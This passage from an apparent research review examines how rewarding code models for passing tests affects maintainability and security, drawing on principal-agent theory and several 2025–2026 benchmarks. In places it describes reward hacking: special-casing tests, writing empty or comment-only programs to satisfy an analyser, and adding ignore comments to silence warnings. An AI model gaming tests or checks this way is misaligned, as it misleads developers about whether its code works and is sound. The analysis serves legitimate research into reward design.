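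The benchmark may also make the models look better than they are, because its tasks come from public projects and a model may have memorized the original fix. Kadam cites a finding that models could identify the buggy file from the issue text alone with up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% on other repositories. A model that has memorized a merged patch can copy its style as well as its logic, and this copying has little to do with training on tests.

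In real projects, people's habits change along with the models. A team that trusts its coding agent may give it larger tasks and read the results less carefully, and both would leave more warnings in the project even if the model's code stayed the same. Cursor also lets users choose among models from several companies, so a project that adopts it may use models trained in different ways.

METR expects better prompts would fix many of the problems. If asking for tidy code is enough to get it, then training on tests has not removed the model's ability to write well, and any harm is limited to the code it writes when nobody asks for tidiness. The agents in METR's study and in Sun and colleagues' received no particular instruction about quality, so the results describe this default behaviour.

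To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training to pass tests. This comparison is missing for readability, as described in earlier sections. METR's blind review method could be used unchanged, with maintainers judging passing patches from both versions for the same tasks without knowing which version wrote each patch.

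## Code that models extend over many rounds

Most software keeps changing after its first version works, so a tangled function may cause little trouble when a model writes it but much more a year later. The 1991 paper analyzes a job with similarly delayed effects, in which a worker produces output and also looks after a valuable asset, such as a machine or a shop.

### Output and the care of an asset

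The agent spends $t_1$ on production and $t_2$ on care. Production brings in $B(t_1)$, which the principal can measure only with noise. Care changes the asset's value by $V(t_2)$, which she cannot measure because assets are hard to value. As with the home contractor, the agent's cost depends only on total effort and is lowest at $\bar t$, the amount of work the agent does without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom compare an employee, who works with an asset the firm owns, with an independent contractor, who owns the asset. Whoever owns the asset keeps $V$. Their second proposition assumes that dividing $\bar t$ between the two tasks is worth more than the best the agent could do with either task alone. The best contract for an employee is then a fixed wage, because any bonus for output draws all the effort into production. Whenever a contractor is the better choice, the contract should reward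 output, because otherwise the contractor would put too much work into the asset.

For example, suppose an agent will work eight hours without a bonus, a total of $t$ hours costs $\tfrac{1}{2}(t-8)^2$, and $h$ hours on either task yield $10\sqrt h$. With a fixed wage, the firm can ask for four hours of each task, for a surplus of 40. With a bonus, the agent spends all its time on production, and the surplus is at most about 29.7. If $h$ hours of care yielded only $2\sqrt h$, the surplus under the fixed wage would be about 28.8. The assumption would then fail, and a bonus could be better.

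Fast-food chains fit the pattern. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. The employee's reward is exactly zero only because the tasks are perfect substitutes. Under a more general quadratic cost function, the reward can differ from zero, but it is always smaller than the contractor's.

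### A codebase as the asset

In software, a new feature is the output and the codebase is the asset. Tests measure whether the feature works, but not whether adding it made the next feature harder to add. Rewarding only correctness therefore resembles paying an employee for each piece made on the firm's machine, but not for maintaining the machine.

The comparison fails in some respects. A model's developer can't use the equivalent of a fixed wage, because a model learns nothing when every program earns the same reward. In software, the output and the asset also overlap, because today's feature is part of the code that somebody extends tomorrow. A hidden bug therefore damages both, so rewarding working features protects part of the asset's value.

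The third difference is more encouraging because a developer can measure $V$ directly, though noisily. The developer can copy a codebase and try the same change on two versions of it, whereas an employer can't wear out the same machine twice to compare two workers.

### SlopCodeBench

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs and then extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it starts a new session with the existing code and a new specification, but no record of the earlier conversation. The agent doesn't see the tests. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

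In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it to support the other languages.

The researchers tested 15 models from six providers, using a prompt that asked only for a program satisfying the specification. No model completed any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but in nearly half of those cases it failed a test from an earlier checkpoint.

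Performance also fell as the programs grew. Across the models, the share of checkpoints that passed all core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2. Poor structure may have contributed, but later specifications may also be harder, and no agent attempted them starting from well-structured code for comparison.

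### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. Each function $f$ gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity, $CC$, and its number of source lines, $SLOC$:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

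$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_f \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and four 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others have 25 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into four pieces, each with a complexity below 10, would reduce erosion to zero even if the split didn't make the code clearer. The tangled median function from the first section also scores zero, because its complexity is only 7.

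Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines}\cup\text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

The researchers wrote 137 rules to flag wasteful patterns, such as variables that the program uses only once. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. This kind of copying explains most of the growth in verbosity, since duplication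 rose by 96% while the density of flagged patterns hardly changed.

Average erosion fell in OpenAI's models, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose in Anthropic's, from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. METR's maintainers had ranked GPT-5's code below that of Claude models, so either the ranking has changed since or erosion measures something maintainers care less about.

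All 15 are finished models, so these results are not evidence that training on tests caused the decline. Code written by the same models before that training might decline just as fast from one checkpoint to the next.

### Comparison with human projects

The study applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby code to major frameworks.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
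| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Change in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Change in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Human code therefore usually becomes more verbose too, but by a smaller amount. The rates per step are hard to compare because a step for an agent is one new specification, while a step for a human project is the gap between consecutive sampled commits, which may be months apart. Up to 30 commits were sampled from each project's whole history. Large, mature projects also change more slowly in percentage terms than the agents' small, new programs, even when the new code is bad. It would have been fairer to have human programmers attempt the same 36 problems, but none did.

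A high score does not always mean that code is badly written. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps separate files for each family of models, and these files contain much the same code.

### Better starting code, continued decline

Orlanski and colleagues then told three OpenAI models to avoid specific faults, including very large functions, deep nesting and needless defensive checks.

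| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Passed every test | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Quality | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Quality | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Quality | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

The instructions made the code much cleaner from the first checkpoint, so these models can write tidier code than they do by default. But quality generally still declined at about the same rate, around 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 ended with better code than it started with.

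One likely reason is that the instructions affect new code more than old code. A blog post on an earlier version of the benchmark, *agent copy pasta*, reports that agents extended their programs but did not reorganise them when they should have. The quality prompt may have encouraged this, because from the second checkpoint onwards it told agents to focus only on adding the new features.

That can't be the whole explanation, because code quality also kept declining under another prompt, which told agents at every checkpoint to plan first and to refactor once their solution worked. Training on separate tasks may also contribute, because the reward doesn't cover later changes that reorganising the code could make easier. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

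A cleaner start is still valuable. The instructions lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion by 28 points, while code that loses 1.3 points per checkpoint loses about 9 over the longest problems. The instructions may also have made the code somewhat less correct. With them, GPT 5.5 passed every test at 11 fewer checkpoints, but a few early mistakes could explain this, since one mistake can make every later checkpoint of a problem fail.

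### Does eroded code hinder the next change?

If erosion makes code harder to extend, agents should do worse at the checkpoint after a badly eroded one. The paper's sensitivity analysis correlates several measures with the next checkpoint's pass rate and cost.

| Measure of the current code | Next pass rate | Next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Duplicated share | −0.042 | 0.114 |
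| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion has almost no linear relationship with the pass rate in the next round and accounts for less than 3% of the variation in that round's cost. Program length accounts for about 25% of the variation in cost, perhaps because an agent has more code to read. Changing the complexity threshold or the weight given to length did not make erosion a good predictor. The later correlation gives little support to the preliminary finding that erosion held back progress, which appeared in a blog post announcing the benchmark, *slop code bench*.

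These correlations could hide some harm. An agent that handles more unusual cases writes more branches and also passes more tests, which would offset any damage from the added complexity. Most of the agents' code was heavily eroded, so there were few clean programs for comparison. A better test is to have an agent make the same change in two versions of the code, one more eroded than the other.

### The same task from two histories

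In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once in code with the developers' earlier changes and once in code with its own. The researchers tested five agent systems with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

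Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. Most of this gap came from earlier mistakes. In 68% of cases, the agent's code already failed an earlier test before the new task began, and agents almost never fixed these failures.

The result was different in the 619 cases where the inherited code passed all earlier tests and did not already solve the new task. Agents passed both the new and earlier tests in 57.0% of cases when building on their own code and 54.3% when building on the developers' code. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.5 to +6.1 points. For the new task's tests alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6 points, so building on their own code could still be a modest disadvantage. Six properties of the earlier changes, including size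 and complexity, did not reliably predict when an agent's own code would hinder it.

Code that passes its tests can still cause failures in later tasks. One task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer added a compatible definition for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. In the third task, code from the project's later history relied on the developer's definition, and the agent's version failed eight of ten tests. This was partly bad luck, because the people who wrote the later code were working from the developer's version.

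A similar experiment found a disadvantage to building on agent-written code even when that code passed its tests. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, deleted the bodies of functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed all the existing tests without already solving the benchmark's task. The same agent then attempted that task on its own rewrite and on the original human code.

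Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on their own code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring. In the 454 cases where agents succeeded with only one version, it was the human version 64.3% of the time.

As in the study by Pan and colleagues, standard complexity measures did not explain the failures. The clearest warning sign in the rewritten code was a change in input checks or error handling, such as returning an empty value where the human code would raise an error. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version would succeed by 1.83. Existing tests had missed these differences in behaviour, so some of the harm that seemed to come from poor maintainability was due to incomplete tests.

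The two studies disagree about whether agent code that passes its tests has a further drawback. One possible reason is that Patel and colleagues used older models and, in some benchmarks, much larger changes, which may depend more on the code's structure. Another is that models may have memorised the original fix, which fits the developers' code better than it fits rewritten code. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk, but point out that it should have favoured the developers' code in their passing cases too.

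Other benchmarks also show that long sequences are hard for models. *SWE-CI* (2026) measures maintainability by how well code holds up over a long series of changes, and finds that leading models still struggle to sustain code quality. Orlanski and colleagues cite another benchmark, with 98 milestones, on which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. These results don't show why, because without a second run that starts from human code, the difficulty of the later tasks can't be separated from the effects of the earlier code.

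### Rewards for later changes

A developer could use the two-version method in training by having a second agent extend each program and rewarding the first model if the extension passes its tests. This would put the model in the position of the contractor who owns the asset. No published training run appears to use the method this way. For training on repository issues, Masud and colleagues recommend using the results of the current task's tests as the main reward whenever those tests are available.

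Let $p$ be the chance that a later change to a program succeeds, and let $\gamma$ be the weight of that success in the reward. The expected reward for a program that passes today is then

$$1 + \gamma p$$

Two passing programs no longer earn the same reward if one is easier to extend. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.36$, the odds of clean code over tangled code started at 3 to 2, and a correctness-only reward left them unchanged. With $\gamma = 1$, if later changes succeed 60% of the time on clean code and 40% on tangled code, the ideal odds rise to about 2.6 to 1. If the success rate on tangled code is instead 57%, they rise to only 1.63 to 1.

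A weaker KL penalty would make the ideal solution more sensitive to small differences, but sampling noise would remain. Reliably telling a 60% success rate from 57% takes about 4,200 later attempts on each program, compared with about 95 for telling 60% from 40%. Training doesn't have to tell every pair of programs apart, because small advantages add up over many tasks, but each later attempt takes about as much compute as another task. Noise matters similarly in Proposition 2, where making the agent the owner works best when the asset's returns aren't noisy.

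The evidence so far suggests that structure alone makes little difference to $p$ for capable models, which often pass despite poor structure. The reward would therefore mainly reinforce behaviour that current tests miss, such as the error handling in the study by Patel and colleagues. That would be useful, but adding tests might achieve much of it with fewer resources. Rewarding a low erosion score directly would not be a good substitute, because erosion hardly predicts later success.

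Structure could matter more in larger projects or over dozens of changes. Half the projects Pan and colleagues used had fewer than 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change was 17 lines. A developer could also make the reward more sensitive to structure by choosing harder extensions or having a weaker model attempt them. Another option is to reward cheaper extensions, but given the correlations in SlopCodeBench, this might mostly favour short programs.

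The choice of later tasks would matter too. Pan and colleagues found that an agent's earlier change was more likely to help with the next task when it had touched the functions that task needed. If the training tasks followed a predictable pattern, a model could earn the reward by preparing for the next change in the pattern, leaving users with unused options and layers of abstraction.

In all these experiments, a model made the later changes. Pan and colleagues conclude that protecting later maintenance depends on keeping earlier tests passing, not on reviewing agent code for style. That may hold when only models maintain the code, but a person may need an hour to understand a 240-line function that a model can read in one pass. A reward based on models' later success would not account for that extra time unless people also made some of the changes.

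## Weaker rewards, more measures and divided work

If a bonus for output is damaging quality, an employer can cut the bonus, find a way to measure quality, give the hard-to-measure work to someone else, or forbid the worst shortcuts. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse all of these, and each has a counterpart in training a code model. Which is worth trying depends on whether training on tests fails to improve quality or makes it worse.

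### Weaker rewards

In Equation 7, the best reward for the measured task is weaker when the two tasks are substitutes. A developer can apply this result by training for fewer steps or by raising the KL coefficient $\beta$. Both keep the model closer to where it started, so they can at most preserve quality that the starting model already had. If training on tests leaves quality unchanged, a weaker reward produces fewer correct programs with no gain in quality.

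The loss of correctness can be large. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.36, a starting pass rate of 20% rises to 80%. With $\beta$ at 1, it rises only to 40%, and a starting pass rate of 1% rises to 2.7%.

Stopping training early involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier example where tangled code starts out more common, stopping at a pass rate of 80% instead of 99% leaves quality 0.9 points higher on a 10-point scale. If clean code starts out more common, stopping early lowers both quality and the pass rate.

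One experiment comes close to answering whether there is any quality to protect. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, with several rewards, one of which depended only on tests. They reported how many test tasks each model solved, how many of its programs satisfied an automatic quality check, and how many programs did both. Dividing the third figure by the first gives the share of programs solving their task that also satisfied the quality check, before and after training on tests alone.

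| Tasks and quality check | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 519 programming problems, type checker | 25% → 30% | 20% → 20% | 18% → 18% |
| 164 security-sensitive tasks, security analysis | 29% → 12% | 39% → 27% | 37% → 37% |
| 85 database tasks, security analysis | 49% → 3% | 45% → 7% | 91% → 4% |

On the programming problems, the result looks like neglect. The largest model went from 56 clean programs among 306 that passed to 63 among 346, about 18% in both cases. These numbers are compatible with a real change of up to about six percentage points in either direction. The type checker, MyPy, checks for missing or inconsistent type annotations, which are a small part of maintainability, but this is the closest published result to the missing comparison for readability.

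Code became much less secure on the database tasks, where programs look up records that match a user's input. If a program pastes that input straight into the query, an attacker can add commands of their own, a weakness called SQL injection. The 7-billion-parameter model originally solved 55 of the 85 tasks, 50 of them without a detected weakness. After training on tests, it solved 74, but only three without a detected weakness. Because the trained model failed only 11 tasks, it still solved at least 39 of the original 50. At least 36 of those solutions now had a detected weakness, so a change in which tasks the model solved can't explain the drop.

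The reason is less clear, though pasting input into the query may be easier to apply everywhere than passing it separately, the safe method. But the largest starting model's secure programs passed more often (50 of 75) than its insecure ones (5 of 10), so comparing pass rates beforehand would not have warned a developer. Ten insecure programs is a very small sample, however, and the secure ones may have been for easier tasks. Yao and colleagues also designed their detector to catch as many weaknesses as possible, so some of the flagged programs may be safe. Still, all three sizes of model moved in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

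The 7-billion-parameter model wrote database code that was both correct and secure on 50 of 85 tasks before it was trained on tests, and on only three afterwards. This is the home contractor's case, in which the best bonus is zero. On the other two sets of tasks, training on tests increased the number of programs that were both correct and clean, so a zero reward would have been a mistake. To choose a reward strength between these extremes, a developer would need an experiment that varies the number of training steps or the KL penalty and measures the quality of passing code at each setting. No such experiment appears to have been published.

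### Rewarding tests and program analysis together

Adding a second measure removes the need to weaken the reward on the first. In the worked example with $c = 0.5$, a reward on task 1 alone could achieve a surplus of at most 2.17. If the principal can also measure task 2 without noise and pays the full value of 1 for each, the agent puts 1.33 into each task, and the surplus reaches its maximum of 2.67. However, it is hard to find a second measure good enough to justify that much weight.

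Yao and colleagues call their method REAL. It scores a program with

$$r = \alpha\,r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{function}}$$

where $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of tests passed, and $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if program analysis finds no defect and 0 otherwise. A program that doesn't run gets −1. For security, the analysis traces whether unchecked input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query. For maintainability, it uses MyPy. The two scores get equal weight, and the training algorithm is PPO, an older relative of GRPO.

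The next table gives results on the programming problems for the smallest and largest models, as shares of all 519 tasks.

| Reward | 0.5 billion: correct | Clean | Both | 7 billion: correct | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20% | 22% | 5% | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| Tests only | 25% | 17% | 8% | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| Analysis only | 4% | 100% | 4% | 56% | 94% | 54% |
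| Both (REAL) | 31% | 96% | 29% | 67% | 92% | 62% |

With both rewards, the large model solved as many problems as when trained on tests alone, and over 90% of its programs passed the type checker. There is evidently little trade-off between correctness and clean types here. There was more of a trade-off on the security-sensitive tasks, especially for the smallest model, which solved 59% with the combined reward and 73% with tests alone.

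When only the analysis was rewarded, in early experiments on another dataset, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, in which the analysis finds no defects. The smallest model in the table may have done something similar, since almost all of its programs were free of defects the analysis could find, but almost none were correct. The largest model lost only about three points of correctness. A capable model already writes working programs most of the time, and learning to add type annotations to them may be easier than learning to write nothing.

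The high cleanliness scores need some caution because Yao and colleagues used the same analysis in training and evaluation. The tangled median function from the first section would probably pass MyPy once its first line declared its input and output types, while remaining just as tangled. The score therefore shows that the model learned to annotate types, but not that its code became easier to change. Merely asking for maintainable code did much less, raising the large model's share of correct and clean programs from 11% to 16%.

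A measure must also vary between programs to be useful. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combined tests with a security analyser, but in its 20-prompt pilot every program from every model got a perfect security score.

### A broader score, and a gap in the reward

Robeyns and Aitchison use a wider set of checks that covers maintainability, security, performance and reliability. Their software weights each finding by severity, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault, and turns the weighted total $W$ into a score of $1/(1+W)$. Correct formatting makes up 20% of the reward, the share of tests passed 30% and the quality score 50%. They trained three small models with GRPO on 200 synthetic Python problems and compared each with a control trained without the quality score.

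| Model | Quality: control | With quality reward | Correctness: control | With quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality rose in all three models, but OLMo's correctness fell by more than a quarter. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that their method does not reduce correctness, but this holds only for the two larger models.

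The reward weights may explain this. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has no quality findings earns 0.2 for format and 0.5 for quality, a total of 0.7. A program that passes every test but has two low-severity findings has a quality score of 1/3 and earns only about 0.67. A model that seldom solves the problems can therefore gain more by writing tidy programs that fail than by attempting difficult solutions, and OLMo was the weakest of the three models.

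The best support for this reward is a blind comparison in which annotators preferred the quality-trained Qwen's code in 78.6% of the 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). The annotators judged the code independently of the analysers, so the model learned more than how to exploit the score. However, its code also became more correct, which may partly explain their preference.

### Why a correctness gate helps

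A developer can close the gap by giving credit for quality only to programs that pass. If $f$ is 1 for a passing program and 0 for a failing one, and $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

$$r = f\,(1+\lambda q)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on quality. An empty file now earns nothing, however clean it is, and every passing program earns more than every failing one. Among passing programs, the cleaner ones earn more. In the running example, clean code scores 0.8 and tangled code 0.3. With $\beta = 0.36$ and $\lambda = 1$, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of clean over tangled code by $e^{0.5/0.36}$, or about 4, which takes them from 3 to 2 up to 6 to 1.

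Some evidence for gates comes from systems that revise code after a model has written it. Kadam contrasts two such systems. The first, by Blyth and colleagues, runs analysers in a loop but checks each revision's fitness before accepting it. It raised correctness from 38% to 48%. The second, AutoSafeCoder, reduced security warnings but lowered correctness on HumanEval from 90.9% to 87.8%. The systems differ in other ways, so the gate may not explain the whole difference in results. A separate re-evaluation of security techniques found that between 37% and 60% of the outputs that analysers had classified as secure didn't work.

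A gate allows a comparison of quality only when at least two programs in a group pass. For a task that the model passes 10% of the time, only 19% of groups of eight contain at least two passing programs, so the model learns about quality mostly from easy tasks.

GRPO also makes the weight $\lambda$ on quality less useful. When all eight programs in a group pass, their rewards differ only in quality, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$. If four programs share one quality score and the other four share a lower one, their advantages are about +0.94 and −0.94, however small the difference. A meaningless difference in quality scores can therefore affect training as much as a real one. Leaving out the division would avoid this, as would ignoring differences below some threshold.

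A gate also cannot compensate for poor tests. The special-cased median function passes its three tests and has low complexity, so it would receive the reward for correctness and most of the reward for quality. The rates of special-casing reported earlier matter just as much under a gated reward.

### Learning from pairs of passing programs

Another approach applies the gate when building the training data. In *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100 programs for each of 5,000 tasks and kept only those that passed every test. Three static analysers checked these programs against 527 rules. GPT-4 then repaired one fault at a time, changing as little as possible, and the researchers kept a repair only if the fault was gone and the program still passed. This produced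 3,106 pairs of programs that differ in one fault, such as too many nested loops.

The training makes the repaired version of each pair more likely relative to the faulty one, with extra weight on the words that differ. Because both versions pass the tests, the comparison can't reward a model for giving up correctness. A KL penalty applies to the parts of the program unrelated to the fault.

Lu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-Coder before and after this training, counting only programs that passed. The share with no detected faults rose from 3% to 42% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, from 55% to 91% on LiveCodeBench, and from 15% to 83% on CodeContests. On MBPP and LiveCodeBench, passing programs were no shorter after training, so the improvement there didn't come merely from giving the analysers less code to check.

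Without the KL penalty, the model wrote correct programs less often. On CodeContests, the starting model solved 14.5% of problems within five attempts. The full method raised this to 17.7%, but training without the penalty lowered it to 8.9%, while quality scores stayed competitive. This reverses the problem with training on tests, since quality was the measured task and correctness suffered when nothing held the model near its starting point, even though every program in the training pairs was correct. The result is good evidence that a KL penalty can keep performance on an unmeasured task from getting worse, although it comes from a different kind of training.

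As with REAL, the same rules define the training pairs and the test scores. Lu and colleagues reply that they set out to teach those rules and used new problems for the test. That is a reasonable way to judge the method, but it doesn't show whether the code improved in ways the rules don't cover. Eight reviewers preferred the trained model's program in 78.9% of comparisons and the original model's in 13.3%. They didn't know which model had written which program, but they had first received a refresher on coding standards, which may have drawn their attention to the kinds of fault the training had removed.

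### Model judges and rubrics

Analysers can't check whether a function's name describes what it does or whether a new feature belongs in the file where the model put it. A model judge can evaluate both. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "follows the project's conventions" and "adds no unnecessary code", and convert its output into a reward. Among the developers discussed earlier, Xiaomi rewards quality with a grading model, and Cursor has reward terms for succinctness and style.

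Judges tend to prefer long answers. Kadam cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that much of the improvement in reward during training on human preferences came from longer responses, because the reward models favoured length. Other research has found the same bias in models used as evaluators. Neither finding is specifically about code. But if a judge takes comments and defensive checks as signs of care, a model can raise its score by adding them to every function. Programmers complained about such additions in 2025.

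An analyser that counts faults favours shorter code, since every additional line is a chance to break a rule. The model that Robeyns and Aitchison trained with their quality score wrote shorter code than its control. Combining an analyser with a judge that favours longer code might balance the two biases, and a developer can also correct the judge's score for length, as Kadam does in evaluation. With either step, whatever affects the score still becomes a measured task. For instance, a model can silence a warning without fixing the fault by adding a comment that tells the analyser to ignore the line. Developers can disable such comments. Cursor takes a more general approach and adds reward terms as bad habits appear, but this works only for habits that somebody notices.

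Code that satisfies a proxy can still be unacceptable to reviewers. In a user study of CORE, which uses language models to fix analyser warnings, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyser, according to Kadam.

### Giving the tasks to different agents

If a principal can't measure quality well enough to reward it, she may be able to make it a different worker's job. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that one teacher could teach basic skills and another higher-order thinking. The first teacher could then receive a bonus for test scores without neglecting anything else.

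Their formal model has many small tasks and two identical agents, and each agent's cost depends only on total effort. An agent must then face the same reward on all its tasks (after adjusting for how the signals are scaled), because it would abandon any task that paid less. When a job combines noisy tasks with easily measured ones, strong rewards therefore expose the agent to a lot of risk on the noisy tasks, while weak rewards reduce effort on the easily measured ones.

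In an invented example of the saving, ten tasks need one unit of effort each. The principal can measure six exactly and the other four with an error variance of 1. An agent doing $T$ units of work has a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}T^2$, so it needs a reward of $T$ on each task. The risk coefficient $r$ is 1.

| Division of tasks | Cost of effort | Charge for risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks each | 25 | 50 | 75 |
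| Four noisy tasks for one agent, six exact tasks for the other | 26 | 32 | 58 |

The agent whose tasks are harder to measure accurately does less work for a weaker reward, which lowers the extra pay needed to compensate for risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this pattern is general in their model. No two agents should share responsibility for a task, and one agent should get the tasks that are hardest to measure while the other gets the easiest, even if the agents are identical.

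The proof relies on risk aversion, which has no counterpart in training. The simpler argument about teachers still applies, because a strong reward for one task can't draw effort from another task that someone else does. For code, one model could learn from tests and write the first working version, while a second model, never trained on that reward, reviews or refactors it. The two have separate parameters, so habits that the first acquires on hard problems can't spread to the second. The second model could be the starting model, which still has the habits it learned from human code.

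Refactoring should leave behaviour unchanged, so the existing tests can also check the second model's work and reject a version that breaks something. But the tests can't show whether the new version is any clearer. A developer who wants to train the second model to refactor better therefore faces the same problem of measuring quality.

More fundamentally, the 1991 paper warns that output and quality are not always separable, because a worker can trade attention to detail for speed within a single task. The same problem arises in code. A refactoring model can rename variables and split up a long function, but if the first model chose the wrong overall design, the refactoring model must either rewrite the program or tidy the code and leave the design flaw in place.

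Research on separate reviewers hasn't yet tested this proposal. In Kadam's experiments, a reviewing agent generally did no better than sampling several programs and keeping the best, when both methods used the same number of model calls. But the writer and reviewer were the same model with different instructions, so the experiments tested the value of a second look, not the effect of giving agents different incentives, which is what the theory concerns. To test that effect, researchers could give code from a test-trained model to two refactorers, one trained on tests and one not, and have people compare the results without knowing which refactorer produced them.

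### Restrictions

An employer who can't tell how much time an employee spends on private phone calls can still ban them. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat bans as a substitute for rewards, because when the principal removes an attractive alternative, the agent gives up less by doing the work the principal wants.

Suppose an hour spent on the principal's task is worth 1 to her, and $t$ hours on private business are worth $2\sqrt t$ to the agent. With a reward of 0.8 per hour of work, the agent spends about 1.6 hours on private business. Those hours are worth 2.5 to him and would have been worth only 1.6 to the principal, so allowing them is efficient. With a reward of 0.4, he spends 6.25 hours, which are worth 5 to him but would have been worth 6.25 to her, so she should ban the activity. In this example, a ban is efficient whenever the reward is below 0.5. More generally, the model predicts strict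 rules where performance is hard to measure and rewards are therefore weak, and this is its explanation for bureaucracy.

The relationship between rewards and restrictions is reversed for a code model. An employee's private business earns him money separately, so a stronger reward for his main job draws him away from the business and reduces the need to restrict it. Special-casing raises the rewarded test score, so a stronger reward makes it more attractive. A developer who trains a model hard on tests therefore needs more restrictions.

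The obvious restrictions are to make the tests read-only or to hide them. The earlier experiments showed that a model can still special-case read-only tests, and that hiding works only if it covers everything the program can reach while it runs.

Developers can also restrict the form of the code. This would suit the database tasks, because software can check a clear rule such as "never build a query by pasting in user input". Treating any violation as a failed test would probably have prevented much of the damage from training on tests alone, and developers would not have had to decide how to weigh security against correctness. REAL's equal weights gave a similar result on those tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter model solved 73 of 85 and had no detected weaknesses in its programs.

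Rules of this kind suit faults that are always wrong and easy to recognise, but are less suitable for judgements of degree. A limit on function length may lead a model to cut a long function into arbitrary pieces, and good code sometimes has to exceed the limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that the activity worth banning is the one that would get too much attention, which need not be the least valuable one.

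### Techniques compared at equal cost

Many methods for improving code quality make several calls to a model for each task, so an improvement over a single attempt may come from the extra calls. Kadam controls for this with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws several programs and keeps the one ranked highest, here by a rule that gives weight to the output of static analysers.

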